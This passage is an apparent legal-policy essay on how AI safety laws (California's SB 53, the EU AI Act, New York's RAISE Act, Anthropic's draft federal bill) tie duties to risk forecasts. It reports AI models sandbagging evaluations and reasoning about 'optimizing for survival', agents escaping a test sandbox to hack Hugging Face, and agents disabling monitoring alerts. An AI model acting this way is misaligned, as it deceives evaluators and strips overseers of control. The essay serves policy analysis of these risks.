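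Companies also have a reason to promise less in writing. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher calls that document much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes from the Midas Project's point of view, but the incentive is real, because a company's lawyers will prefer vague promises if only clear ones can bring penalties. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

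A drafter could reduce this problem by borrowing a rule from contract law. When an insurance policy is ambiguous, courts often read it against the insurer, because the insurer chose the words. A statute could likewise hold a company to the more protective reasonable reading of an ambiguous safety framework. Under that rule, OpenAI would have lost the February argument if a court had found the wording ambiguous, and companies would have a strong reason to write clearly. They might also promise less, so the statute would need to set some minimum content for the frameworks.

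### A trial in a biology laboratory

Most of the tests discussed so far measure what a model can do by itself. For biological weapons, what a person can do with the model's help matters more, and a randomised trial is the best way to measure it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial run between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to use large language models or to rely on the internet without them. Participants were given a series of tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators fixed their analysis plan in advance and didn't know who was in which group.

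Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did slightly better on the individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

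This is much better evidence than a quiz, because participants had to do the work with their hands. It also casts doubt on quizzes as evidence. In the same system card that covers its cyber tests, OpenAI reports that all the models it compared beat the median expert on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. Models from the previous summer were already scoring well on such tests, but beginners with access to them barely outperformed beginners without them.

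But the trial was too small to rule out an effect that would matter. A rough calculation from the published numbers gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of models on the completion rate, from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6. An increase of 6 points would nearly double the rate without models. In the earlier example of a capability threshold, a regulator would tolerate a 10% success rate among volunteers. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so even a trial of this size couldn't show that a model was below the 10% limit.

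The same trial again leads to opposite results depending on who has the burden of proof. A regulator would fail to prove from it that mid-2025 models substantially help novices, but a developer would probably also fail to prove that they don't, unless "substantially" meant something like a tripling.

The trial also tested beginners working for a few weeks. A trained biologist might gain more or less from a model than a beginner would, and a determined group could work for a year.

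### Asking experts for a forecast

Shortly before the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute had tried to estimate the danger itself. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a demanding troubleshooting test, but fell to 0.4% if models also had stronger safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

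These figures account for things a laboratory trial can't measure, including how many people would attempt an attack and whether it would spread. If they are right, precautions could remove most of the added danger. However, nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% or 1.5% a year soon enough to be useful, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave about rare events.

The experts did badly on one part of the survey that was easy to check. Most expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had probably done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

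This does not show that the risk had reached 1.5%. The experts were probably imagining a model that could match virologists in general, and the later trial suggests that a model can pass a written test without helping much with lab work. The forecast also concerned AI as a whole, so a regulator who had to show that one company's model materially contributed to the risk couldn't attribute the entire increase of 1.2 percentage points to that model.

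A legislature can best use the forecast to decide whether to require testing and safeguards at all, since that decision depends on an overall estimate of the danger. The trial is better evidence of whether particular models have crossed a capability threshold, provided those models are still current.

### Old results and models that recognise tests

The trial's null result applies to the models that participants used, which date from the summer of 2025. Developers have since released many stronger models, so the result doesn't show that models from late 2026 are safe. OpenAI's cyber results show how much can change between one coding model and the next. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

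A positive result stays valid longer than a negative one. If a model could help a beginner make a virus in 2025, a stronger successor without safeguards can very likely do so too. A statute could therefore let a finding of danger stand until someone rebuts it, while a finding of safety would lapse after, for example, six months or when the developer released a more capable model. This would require more frequent trials, and a trial like Hong's takes months to organise and complete.

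Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real transcript, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, and some do. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. OpenAI reports that in some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its release. Apollo found low rates of covert behaviour overall.

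A negative result can be much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model might fail the test on purpose. Suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability, and their test detects it nine times out of ten when it is present and never gives a false positive. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 4%. But suppose a model with the ability also has a 50% chance of recognising the test and deliberately failing. The test then detects only 45% of models with the ability, and a failure lowers the estimate only to about 19%. If a rule required the chance to be below 5%, the developer would meet it in the first case but not in the second.

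A success on the test is still as informative as before, because a model can't display an ability it lacks. Testers can also make it harder for a model to hide abilities. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they can't make the model look less capable, although this doesn't catch deliberately wrong answers. Testers can also train a copy of the model to do well on the task, which tends to bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses. Rules could reasonably require a developer to show that it tried such training before a negative result counts in its favor.

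## Matching the obligation to the strength of the forecast

Even after careful testing, a regulator may know only that a model has between a 5% and a 20% chance of enabling a disaster. Most people would let the regulator demand some paperwork on that evidence, but fewer would let it take a product away from millions of customers. The natural principle is to require a stronger forecast for duties that cost or restrict more. English child protection law already works this way, since a council needs less evidence to investigate a family than a court needs to take a child into care.

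The earlier decision rule for precautions supports this principle only in part, because it compares a duty's cost with the expected loss it averts. Suppose the feared loss is $100 billion. A published safety plan that costs $10 million and averts a thousandth of the expected loss is worthwhile if the harm is more than 10% likely. Withdrawing the model costs $4.5 billion, 450 times as much, but it averts nine-tenths of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile at a lower probability, anything above 5%.

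That comparison leaves out the main purpose of a safety plan, which is to give the government information for later decisions. A legislature can reasonably require a plan before it has any forecast about a particular model. A withdrawal, by contrast, affects one company and its customers, and a mistaken one is hard to undo after the customers have moved to a rival.

### Eight duties, from lightest to heaviest

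| Duty | A real provision | What someone must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | EU AI Act: tell the AI Office within two weeks | Training has passed 10²⁵ operations, or will |
| Publish a safety framework | California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Assess and report risk | SB 53: regular summaries of risk from internal use | The same |
| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53: no retaliation against safety staff | The employee's reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger", or a breach of the Act |
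| Accept audits | Illinois: a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer's size |
| Add safeguards | EU AI Act, Article 93 | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk |
| Delay release | New York's RAISE Act as first passed | An "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| Withdraw the model | EU AI Act, Article 93 | That the step is "necessary and appropriate" |

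The order from lighter to heavier duties is rough, since an audit can cost more than an extra filter on a model's answers. But the laws broadly follow the principle. Most of the lighter duties require no prediction about the particular model, while the heavier ones require a judgment about danger.

Whistleblower protection departs from the principle that a light obligation can rest on a weak forecast. It burdens developers very little, yet an employee who warns of a catastrophe must have good grounds for the forecast and could lose their job if a court finds those grounds inadequate. A drafter who followed the principle would protect any honest warning.

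The Illinois audit can be done without a forecast and does not produce one, but it can improve forecasts that others make, because an auditor may find that a company skipped tests it had promised to run.

### California's deadlines and penalties

Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The shorter deadline depends on a forecast, but if the forecast is wrong, the developer has only reported two weeks early.

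Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developers propose in writing.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General can prove any of these violations without showing that a model is dangerous, which makes the duties much easier to enforce than a ban. But the penalty is small relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour. If it expects an embarrassing report to cost it a week's sales, it would save money by withholding the report and paying the penalty.

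Other legislators have proposed or enacted larger penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House, has similar reporting deadlines but penalties of up to $1 million a day. A three-month violation could cost about $90 million. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same $20 billion company could owe $600 million.

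SB 53 lets a covered employee who suffers retaliation ask a court for an injunction, but it gives California no power to halt a model's training or release. An Attorney General who wants to do that has to use older laws, as in the suit against OpenAI.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act also lets regulators escalate their demands in steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also start an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer may have to provide access to the model through its programming interface, or even its source code.

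Article 93 then lets the Commission request that a developer take steps to comply with the Act, take steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" and make any promises the developer offers binding. A developer that refuses a requested measure risks the 3% fine.

The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal lacks this condition, leaving only the general requirement that all three kinds of measure be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission needs a stated level of evidence to ask for a better filter but not to take the product off the market. A court would almost certainly demand good evidence anyway, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The sensible way to fix this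 drafting flaw is to apply the evidence test to withdrawal as well.

### New York's abandoned ban

The first version of New York's RAISE Act banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which was a stronger restriction than anything in SB 53. The developer judged that risk itself and needed no official's approval to release the model, but the Attorney General could seek penalties if it judged wrongly.

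The March 2026 amendments removed the ban when they brought the law into line with California's. Governor Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity was general, but it fits the ban best. The first version attached the Act's heaviest duty to one of its vaguest phrases, so a developer with a 2% estimate, its insurer and its investors could not tell whether release was legal.

SB 1047 used the same phrase for the same purpose, and Newsom vetoed it. Neither governor's decision shows that a release ban can't work. New York could have kept the ban and defined the risk more tightly, or required an independent finding before the ban applied, but legislators instead kept the duties that don't require a forecast.

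### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft federal law. The draft would let the government stop models, a power none of the three states has created, but only if a demanding test is met.

Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to a Reuters account carried by CNA (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the risk as "near-term", which may be a little looser than "imminent".

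The list is narrower than California's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without supervision. The draft apparently gives no power to block a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, however strong the evidence. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that the list also omits AI-powered fraud.

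The process would have several steps:

1. An outside evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce periodically reviews the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
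3. Commerce makes its own determination and may ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order.
4. The judge decides whether to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend its development, release or internal use.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who found further hurdles in the text. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of refusing one.

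Each additional point Commerce must prove lowers its chance of winning, even when the model really is dangerous. Suppose it has a 70% chance of persuading the judge on each of four points: the size of the harm, its imminence, the lack of an alternative, and the balance of harms. If the four are independent, Commerce wins only 24% of the time. In practice the points overlap, so its chances would be somewhere between 24% and 70%.

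Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft's 50-casualty and $1 billion figures came directly from California law. That is true, but California uses them to help determine what a company must assess and write about, while the draft uses them to determine whether a judge may stop a model that could kill 40 people. In the same reply, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

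The draft also departs from Anthropic's earlier proposals. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) listed automated AI research as a fourth risk. It suggested that an agency might act when a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards in use. Imminence was only a reason to act faster, and could justify a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it. The October draft makes imminence a condition for stopping a model at all.

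### Why "imminent" may come too late

If the evaluator reports after three days, Commerce takes ten more to write its determination and the judge takes a week, the order arrives on day 20, too late to prevent any attack before then. If the judge reads "imminent" as "within two weeks", the order would come too late for every attack that meets the standard.

Biological weapons make the problem worse because the model's contribution comes long before the deaths. Suppose a group gets usable instructions from a model in January and releases a virus in October. Suspending the model would help in January, when no deaths are imminent, but not in October, when the group no longer needs it. The same difficulty arises when a model escapes control, because an order against the developer does little once a copy is running on somebody else's servers.

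Cimino compared the power to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and the laws on those dangers contain a better definition of "imminent." Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets a court act on a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act similarly treats a risk as imminent if the injury is likely before a final rule could protect people. In both statutes, the meaning of "imminent" depends on how long the slower remedies take. An AI bill could go further and treat a risk as imminent when waiting would mean missing the last useful moment to intervene, a definition that would cover the January instructions.

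Mowshowitz objects to the workplace comparison because a factory accident doesn't threaten permanent loss of control over the future. He wants the government to suspend first and argue in court afterwards. He also says the July attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything under the draft's figures, but that seems too strong. According to Cimino, the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so the attack would probably have led to one. It probably would not have led to a court order without a forecast of something much worse.

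The evidence may be a bigger weakness than the wording. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall but criticised it for not requiring evaluators to hold a government licence. Without licensing, he expects evaluators to compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome review. An evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason not to find an imminent risk, and Commerce may have no other source of information from inside the company.

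### The case for a high bar

Suspending a model does real damage if the forecast is wrong. A company that earns $20 billion a year from one model loses about $1 billion in a 19-day suspension, and its customers lose the work they had built around the model. The suspension costs the company as much as the smallest property loss in the draft, so it isn't worth imposing to prevent a possible loss of that size. This argument is much weaker for deaths, because money can't make up for them.

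An official could also abuse the power. Cimino said that it should be "guarded against abuse" but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. Bullock thinks the draft is weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, but he acknowledged that a drafter might sensibly limit emergency powers if a President could use them against a company he disliked.

Anthropic had recent reason to worry, because the federal government had already taken frontier models off the market under rules that contain no test of catastrophic risk. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

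That episode supports court review and equal treatment of developers. It doesn't support an "imminent" standard, since a judge applying a "significant risk" test can guard against a political vendetta just as well. The episode also exposes an apparent conflict over export orders that force a company to shut down its model. Cimino said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, but the reported text bars every other agency from suspending a model.

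The height of the threshold matters more when federal law pre-empts, or displaces, state law. Calvin says the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model to protect residents from an imminent catastrophe. If so, Californians could lose a remedy they have now and gain one that Commerce might rarely be able to use. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the pre-emption language.

### Amodei's five principles

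Anthropic's chief executive proposed something considerably stronger on 30 November. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles for a law covering only frontier companies:

- Developers would assess risk each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
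- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
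- An agency would set capability thresholds and block training or release beyond them unless safety had improved to match. Amodei gives no figures.

"Unacceptable risk" is close to the "unreasonable risk" that New York dropped, but here a regulator would apply the standard after independent tests, so a developer would at least learn whether it had met it. Amodei also wants federal law to preserve existing liability and leave states mostly free to go further, as passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* show.

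The waiting period is the most useful idea for a drafter. It restricts a developer more than a reporting requirement does, but nobody has to prove that the particular model is dangerous, because the jump in ability triggers it. It also ends automatically, so a mistaken wait delays the developer by weeks. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

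In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue against judging models one at a time. They say nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so companies would continue as before with "a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for matching duties to forecasts, because if forecasts about individual models are always weak, a law that requires a strong forecast before imposing a heavy duty will never impose one. Automatic waits and putting the burden of proof on the developer both partly answer the objection.

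Bullock agreed with much of the essay but noted that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, its own October draft, which contained none of these stronger measures. Amodei has promised to make the principles a priority. Whether the company supports a bill that contains them will show if he has kept that promise.

### The Casar-Sanders bill

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to make the forecast once and for all. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on developing or releasing artificial superintelligence. It also proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, a developer would need federal approval before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*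 (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

The summary defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models on sale in 2026 already meet the second definition.

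No official would have to estimate how likely a particular system is to cause harm. The heaviest duty would therefore apply without an individual forecast, which seems to reverse the principle that heavier duties need stronger forecasts. Supporters would answer that the loss could be total and permanent, so even a modest general forecast is enough. The decision rule allows that answer in theory, but a criminal law still needs a boundary that a developer can recognise before crossing it, and "a broad range of domains or tasks" doesn't provide one.

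The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress and will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts 56 Democratic senators after the November elections. That puts the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster within reach, but not the 67 needed to override a veto. He thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract such a majority, but strong limits on development would not yet.

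### One danger, three estimates

Suppose a large Californian developer released a model in February. Its assessors estimate the yearly chance that somebody uses the model to start an epidemic that kills 1,000 people. They put it at 0.1% on 1 March, then raise it after new tests to 1% on 1 April and 10% on 1 May. No attack has occurred, and the model has not deceived its developer.

| Estimate | Expected deaths a year | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft bill |
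|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Framework and release report already required; unclear whether the risk is "material" | Testing, safety plan and outside evaluation already required |
| 1% | 10 | No new duty, unless the company's own framework creates one | No new duty, unless the evaluator calls the risk imminent |
| 10% | 100 | The same, though staff who raise the alarm are on much firmer ground | If the risk is imminent: a report within 72 hours, then possibly a court order |

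Under SB 53, a hundredfold increase in the danger changes almost none of the developer's obligations. No critical safety incident has occurred, so neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour reporting deadline applies. The developer published its main report at release and need not publish another until it releases a new or substantially modified model. Its regular summaries to the state cover internal use, but this danger comes from customers' use. SB 53 forbids materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, so the developer would be unwise to repeat its March statement in May, but it could stay silent. Any duty to add safeguards depends on the capability thresholds the developer wrote for itself.

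Even if the danger came from internal use, the summaries would be poorly timed. One sent on 1 March would give an estimate of 0.1%, and the next would be due around 1 June, a month after the estimate reached 10%.

The result under Anthropic's draft depends on how "imminent" is interpreted, and published accounts of the bill give no percentage or period for it. A 10% chance over a year is about 0.9% over the next month, so the developer's lawyers would say that no epidemic is imminent. The government's lawyers would reply that the risk exists today, even if the deaths come later. The government should win under the workplace-safety reading if customers could get the dangerous help before slower remedies took effect.

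Someone outside the company also has to learn about the 10% estimate. The developer holds that estimate, but the 72-hour deadline applies only to the evaluator and starts only when an assessment is complete. Anthropic's June framework called for risk reports every six months, and the whole increase would fall between two reports. Bullock says the draft would keep evaluators working continuously with better access to information, so an alert evaluator might learn of the new estimate within days.

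The EU comes closer to an answer, because Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The duty applies even without an incident or an imminent threat, so a European regulator could ask on 1 April what the developer had done about the new 1% estimate.

American drafters could fill most of this gap with little burden by requiring a developer to report privately within a few days whenever its own estimate of a listed danger rises tenfold. Because reporting doesn't restrict what the developer can do, even a very uncertain estimate would be enough to justify requiring it. Drafters would also have to require new estimates on a fixed schedule, or a developer could avoid reporting by not updating its old one.

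## Dealing with harms that the statute did not describe

A duty to report a tenfold rise in a listed danger does not cover dangers that aren't on the list. The drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention also risked leaving something out when they listed five reasons for persecution. Four of them (race, religion, nationality and political opinion) matched persecutions the drafters had just lived through. Sweden's delegate proposed the fifth, membership of a "particular social group", late in the negotiations because he thought the draft left out some people whom governments had persecuted. The other delegates accepted it with almost no discussion, so judges have had very little guidance on what it means.

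### Stretching the fifth ground

In Matter of Acosta (1985), the source of the four facts that Justice Powell relied on, the Board of Immigration Appeals worked out the meaning of "particular social group" from the rest of the list. Acosta had driven a taxi in El Salvador and belonged to a drivers' cooperative, and guerrillas had threatened drivers who refused to join their strikes. The Board reasoned that a general phrase in a list should cover the same kind of thing as the specific words around it. People cannot change their race, and nobody should have to give up a religion or a political opinion. The Board therefore defined a particular social group as one whose members share something they cannot, or should not have to, change. Taxi drivers did not qualify because they could find other work.

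The test still covered people the drafters had never discussed. In 1990 the Board accepted that a gay man from Cuba belonged to a particular social group.

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a similar test in Canada v. Ward (1993). Patrick Ward had joined a paramilitary organisation in Northern Ireland and was told to guard hostages. He let them escape when he learned that his comrades were going to kill them, and the organisation tortured him and sentenced him to death. The judges thought the phrase "particular social group" could cover groups based on sex, language or sexual orientation, but not members of a paramilitary organisation. But they sent Ward's refugee claim back for another hearing because freeing the hostages could count as expressing a political opinion.

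In Islam and Shah (1999), two Pakistani women feared false accusations of adultery after their husbands had forced them out of their homes. The House of Lords held by four votes to one that women in Pakistan were a particular social group, because the state denied them protection that it gave to men. Lord Hoffmann compared them to a Jewish shopkeeper in Nazi Germany whose business rival attacks him out of greed, knowing that the police won't protect a Jew. The judges also held that the group must exist independently of the persecution, because otherwise any set of victims would qualify by definition. A ban on any AI that "could lead to" extinction is similarly circular.

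Rulings can also narrow an open phrase. The American Board later added requirements, including that society must see the group as distinct. In 2018 Attorney General Sessions ruled that women fleeing violent partners would generally not qualify for asylum, and in 2021 Attorney General Garland withdrew that ruling. The outcome of a woman's case could therefore depend on the year of her hearing, even if the evidence was the same.

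### Where the stretching stopped

Ioane Teitiota moved to New Zealand in 2007 from Kiribati, a country of low coral islands in the Pacific. On its crowded main island, seawater had spoiled wells and crops, and people fought over land. A New Zealand tribunal believed his account but refused him refugee status in 2013, because nobody was persecuting him and the sea threatened everyone there, whatever their race, religion or politics. His lawyers argued that the countries producing greenhouse gases were the persecutors. A High Court judge replied that refugees flee their persecutors, whereas Teitiota was seeking refuge in one of the countries he accused. New Zealand's highest court refused him permission to appeal in July 2015, though it left open whether environmental damage could ever support a refugee claim. New Zealand deported him that September.

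A broad reading of "particular social group" couldn't have helped, because the claim also lacked a persecutor. Judges can extend a category by analogy, but they are much less willing to remove an element of the test.

Teitiota then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee under a treaty that protects the right to life in general terms. The committee rejected his complaint in a decision published in January 2020. The majority accepted that Kiribati might become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, but thought this left time for the government and other countries to protect its people. One dissenter compared the deportation to forcing a drowning man back onto a sinking ship because other passengers were still aboard.

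However, the Committee held that climate change could become severe enough to make a deportation unlawful, and that conditions might violate the right to life well before a country was under water. The more general law therefore covered a harm that refugee law could not, but its threshold was high enough that Teitiota still lost. California's Attorney General has tried something similar with AI.

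### A crime without a criminal

SB 53 has its own open category. One route to a catastrophic risk is a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Because the clause refers to crimes, it covers methods of committing them that nobody has thought of yet. Emptying customers' bank accounts would count as theft whether the model guessed their passwords or imitated their voices, and developers can look up the legal definition of theft.

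The clause is hard to apply to these crimes because they depend on what the offender intended or knew. In California, murder requires malice, and theft usually requires an intent to keep the property from its owner. The clause replaces the model with a human but does not specify what that human intended or knew.

Suppose a hospital lets a model control its energy use, and the model cuts power to a ward to meet a savings target, killing 60 patients. A person who did this knowing the patients would die could be guilty of murder, but one who carelessly forgot to check would be guilty of involuntary manslaughter at most, which isn't on the statute's list of crimes. Whether the model's conduct counts as murder therefore depends on what the model knew. If it doesn't, a danger of 60 deaths falls outside the definition, because the model was doing the job it was given and did not attack a computer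 system, so the conduct doesn't qualify in any other way.

A court could infer a model's intent from its actions and written reasoning, much as juries infer a defendant's intent from actions and messages. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision.

California's SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act referred to any crime in the state's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This would probably have included manslaughter, arson and kidnapping, but a court would still have had to decide how a model can be reckless. It would be simpler to describe the act alone: killing or injuring people, taking or destroying property, or entering a computer system without permission. That would also cover pure accidents, which is reasonable in a definition that determines what a company must assess. A law that punished somebody for the result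 would need to consider the developer's state of mind, which courts know how to do.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, where OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the attack allegedly involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days. News accounts mention no deaths or injuries.

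If both models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, SB 53 covers them. The attack matched two of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise under the Act, because it was an unsupervised cyberattack and the models had evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the Act's thresholds for casualties and damage.

But the small harm in July doesn't settle whether there is a catastrophic risk, because a similar attack on a different target might do much more damage. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), citing NPR, reports that California's complaint refers to fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospital systems and banks. The July attack is good evidence that models can escape and break into a company, but weaker evidence that they could shut down a power grid, which may be better defended.

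Even if the risk is catastrophic, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it was a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not. Hugging Face suffered some harm, but no catastrophe occurred |
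| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The second row depends on what "materialised" means. The Act defines a catastrophic risk by its casualties or damage, so the more natural reading is that the risk materialises only when they occur. A lawyer could still argue that the risk was a loss of control, that it did happen, and that any harm from it counts.

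Under the last row, an incident can qualify without anyone being hurt, but the model has to use deception, and a model can escape without deceiving anyone. If the agents disguised their activity from OpenAI, the incident may qualify, but finding a hole in the network probably wouldn't be enough. OpenAI might reply that all this happened during a test, but the Act excludes only tests designed to provoke this kind of deception, and a test of hacking skill has a different purpose.

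The complaint cites a later discovery that fits this category better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That looks much more like getting around a developer's controls, although the deception and the higher risk would still need proof.

California may therefore have had no right to a report on the best-known AI safety incident of the year. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed one anyway, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

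### Why injuries are a poor trigger for reports

This gap was partly deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Yet the California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that the authorities would learn from timely reports about "ongoing and emerging risks", which can include risks that haven't hurt anyone yet.

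According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose one loss of control in 200 injures somebody. The chance that none of 80 would injure anyone is 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%. A state that receives reports only of injuries would then probably have received none, although it could have learned a good deal from the 80 incidents about how models escape. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of near misses. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, so that pilots can describe mistakes without reporting themselves to the agency that could punish them.

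The EU's definition is somewhat broader. Its AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Based on the known facts, the July attack doesn't meet either of the first two criteria. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it isn't critical infrastructure in the way a power station is, and the disruption doesn't appear to have been irreversible.

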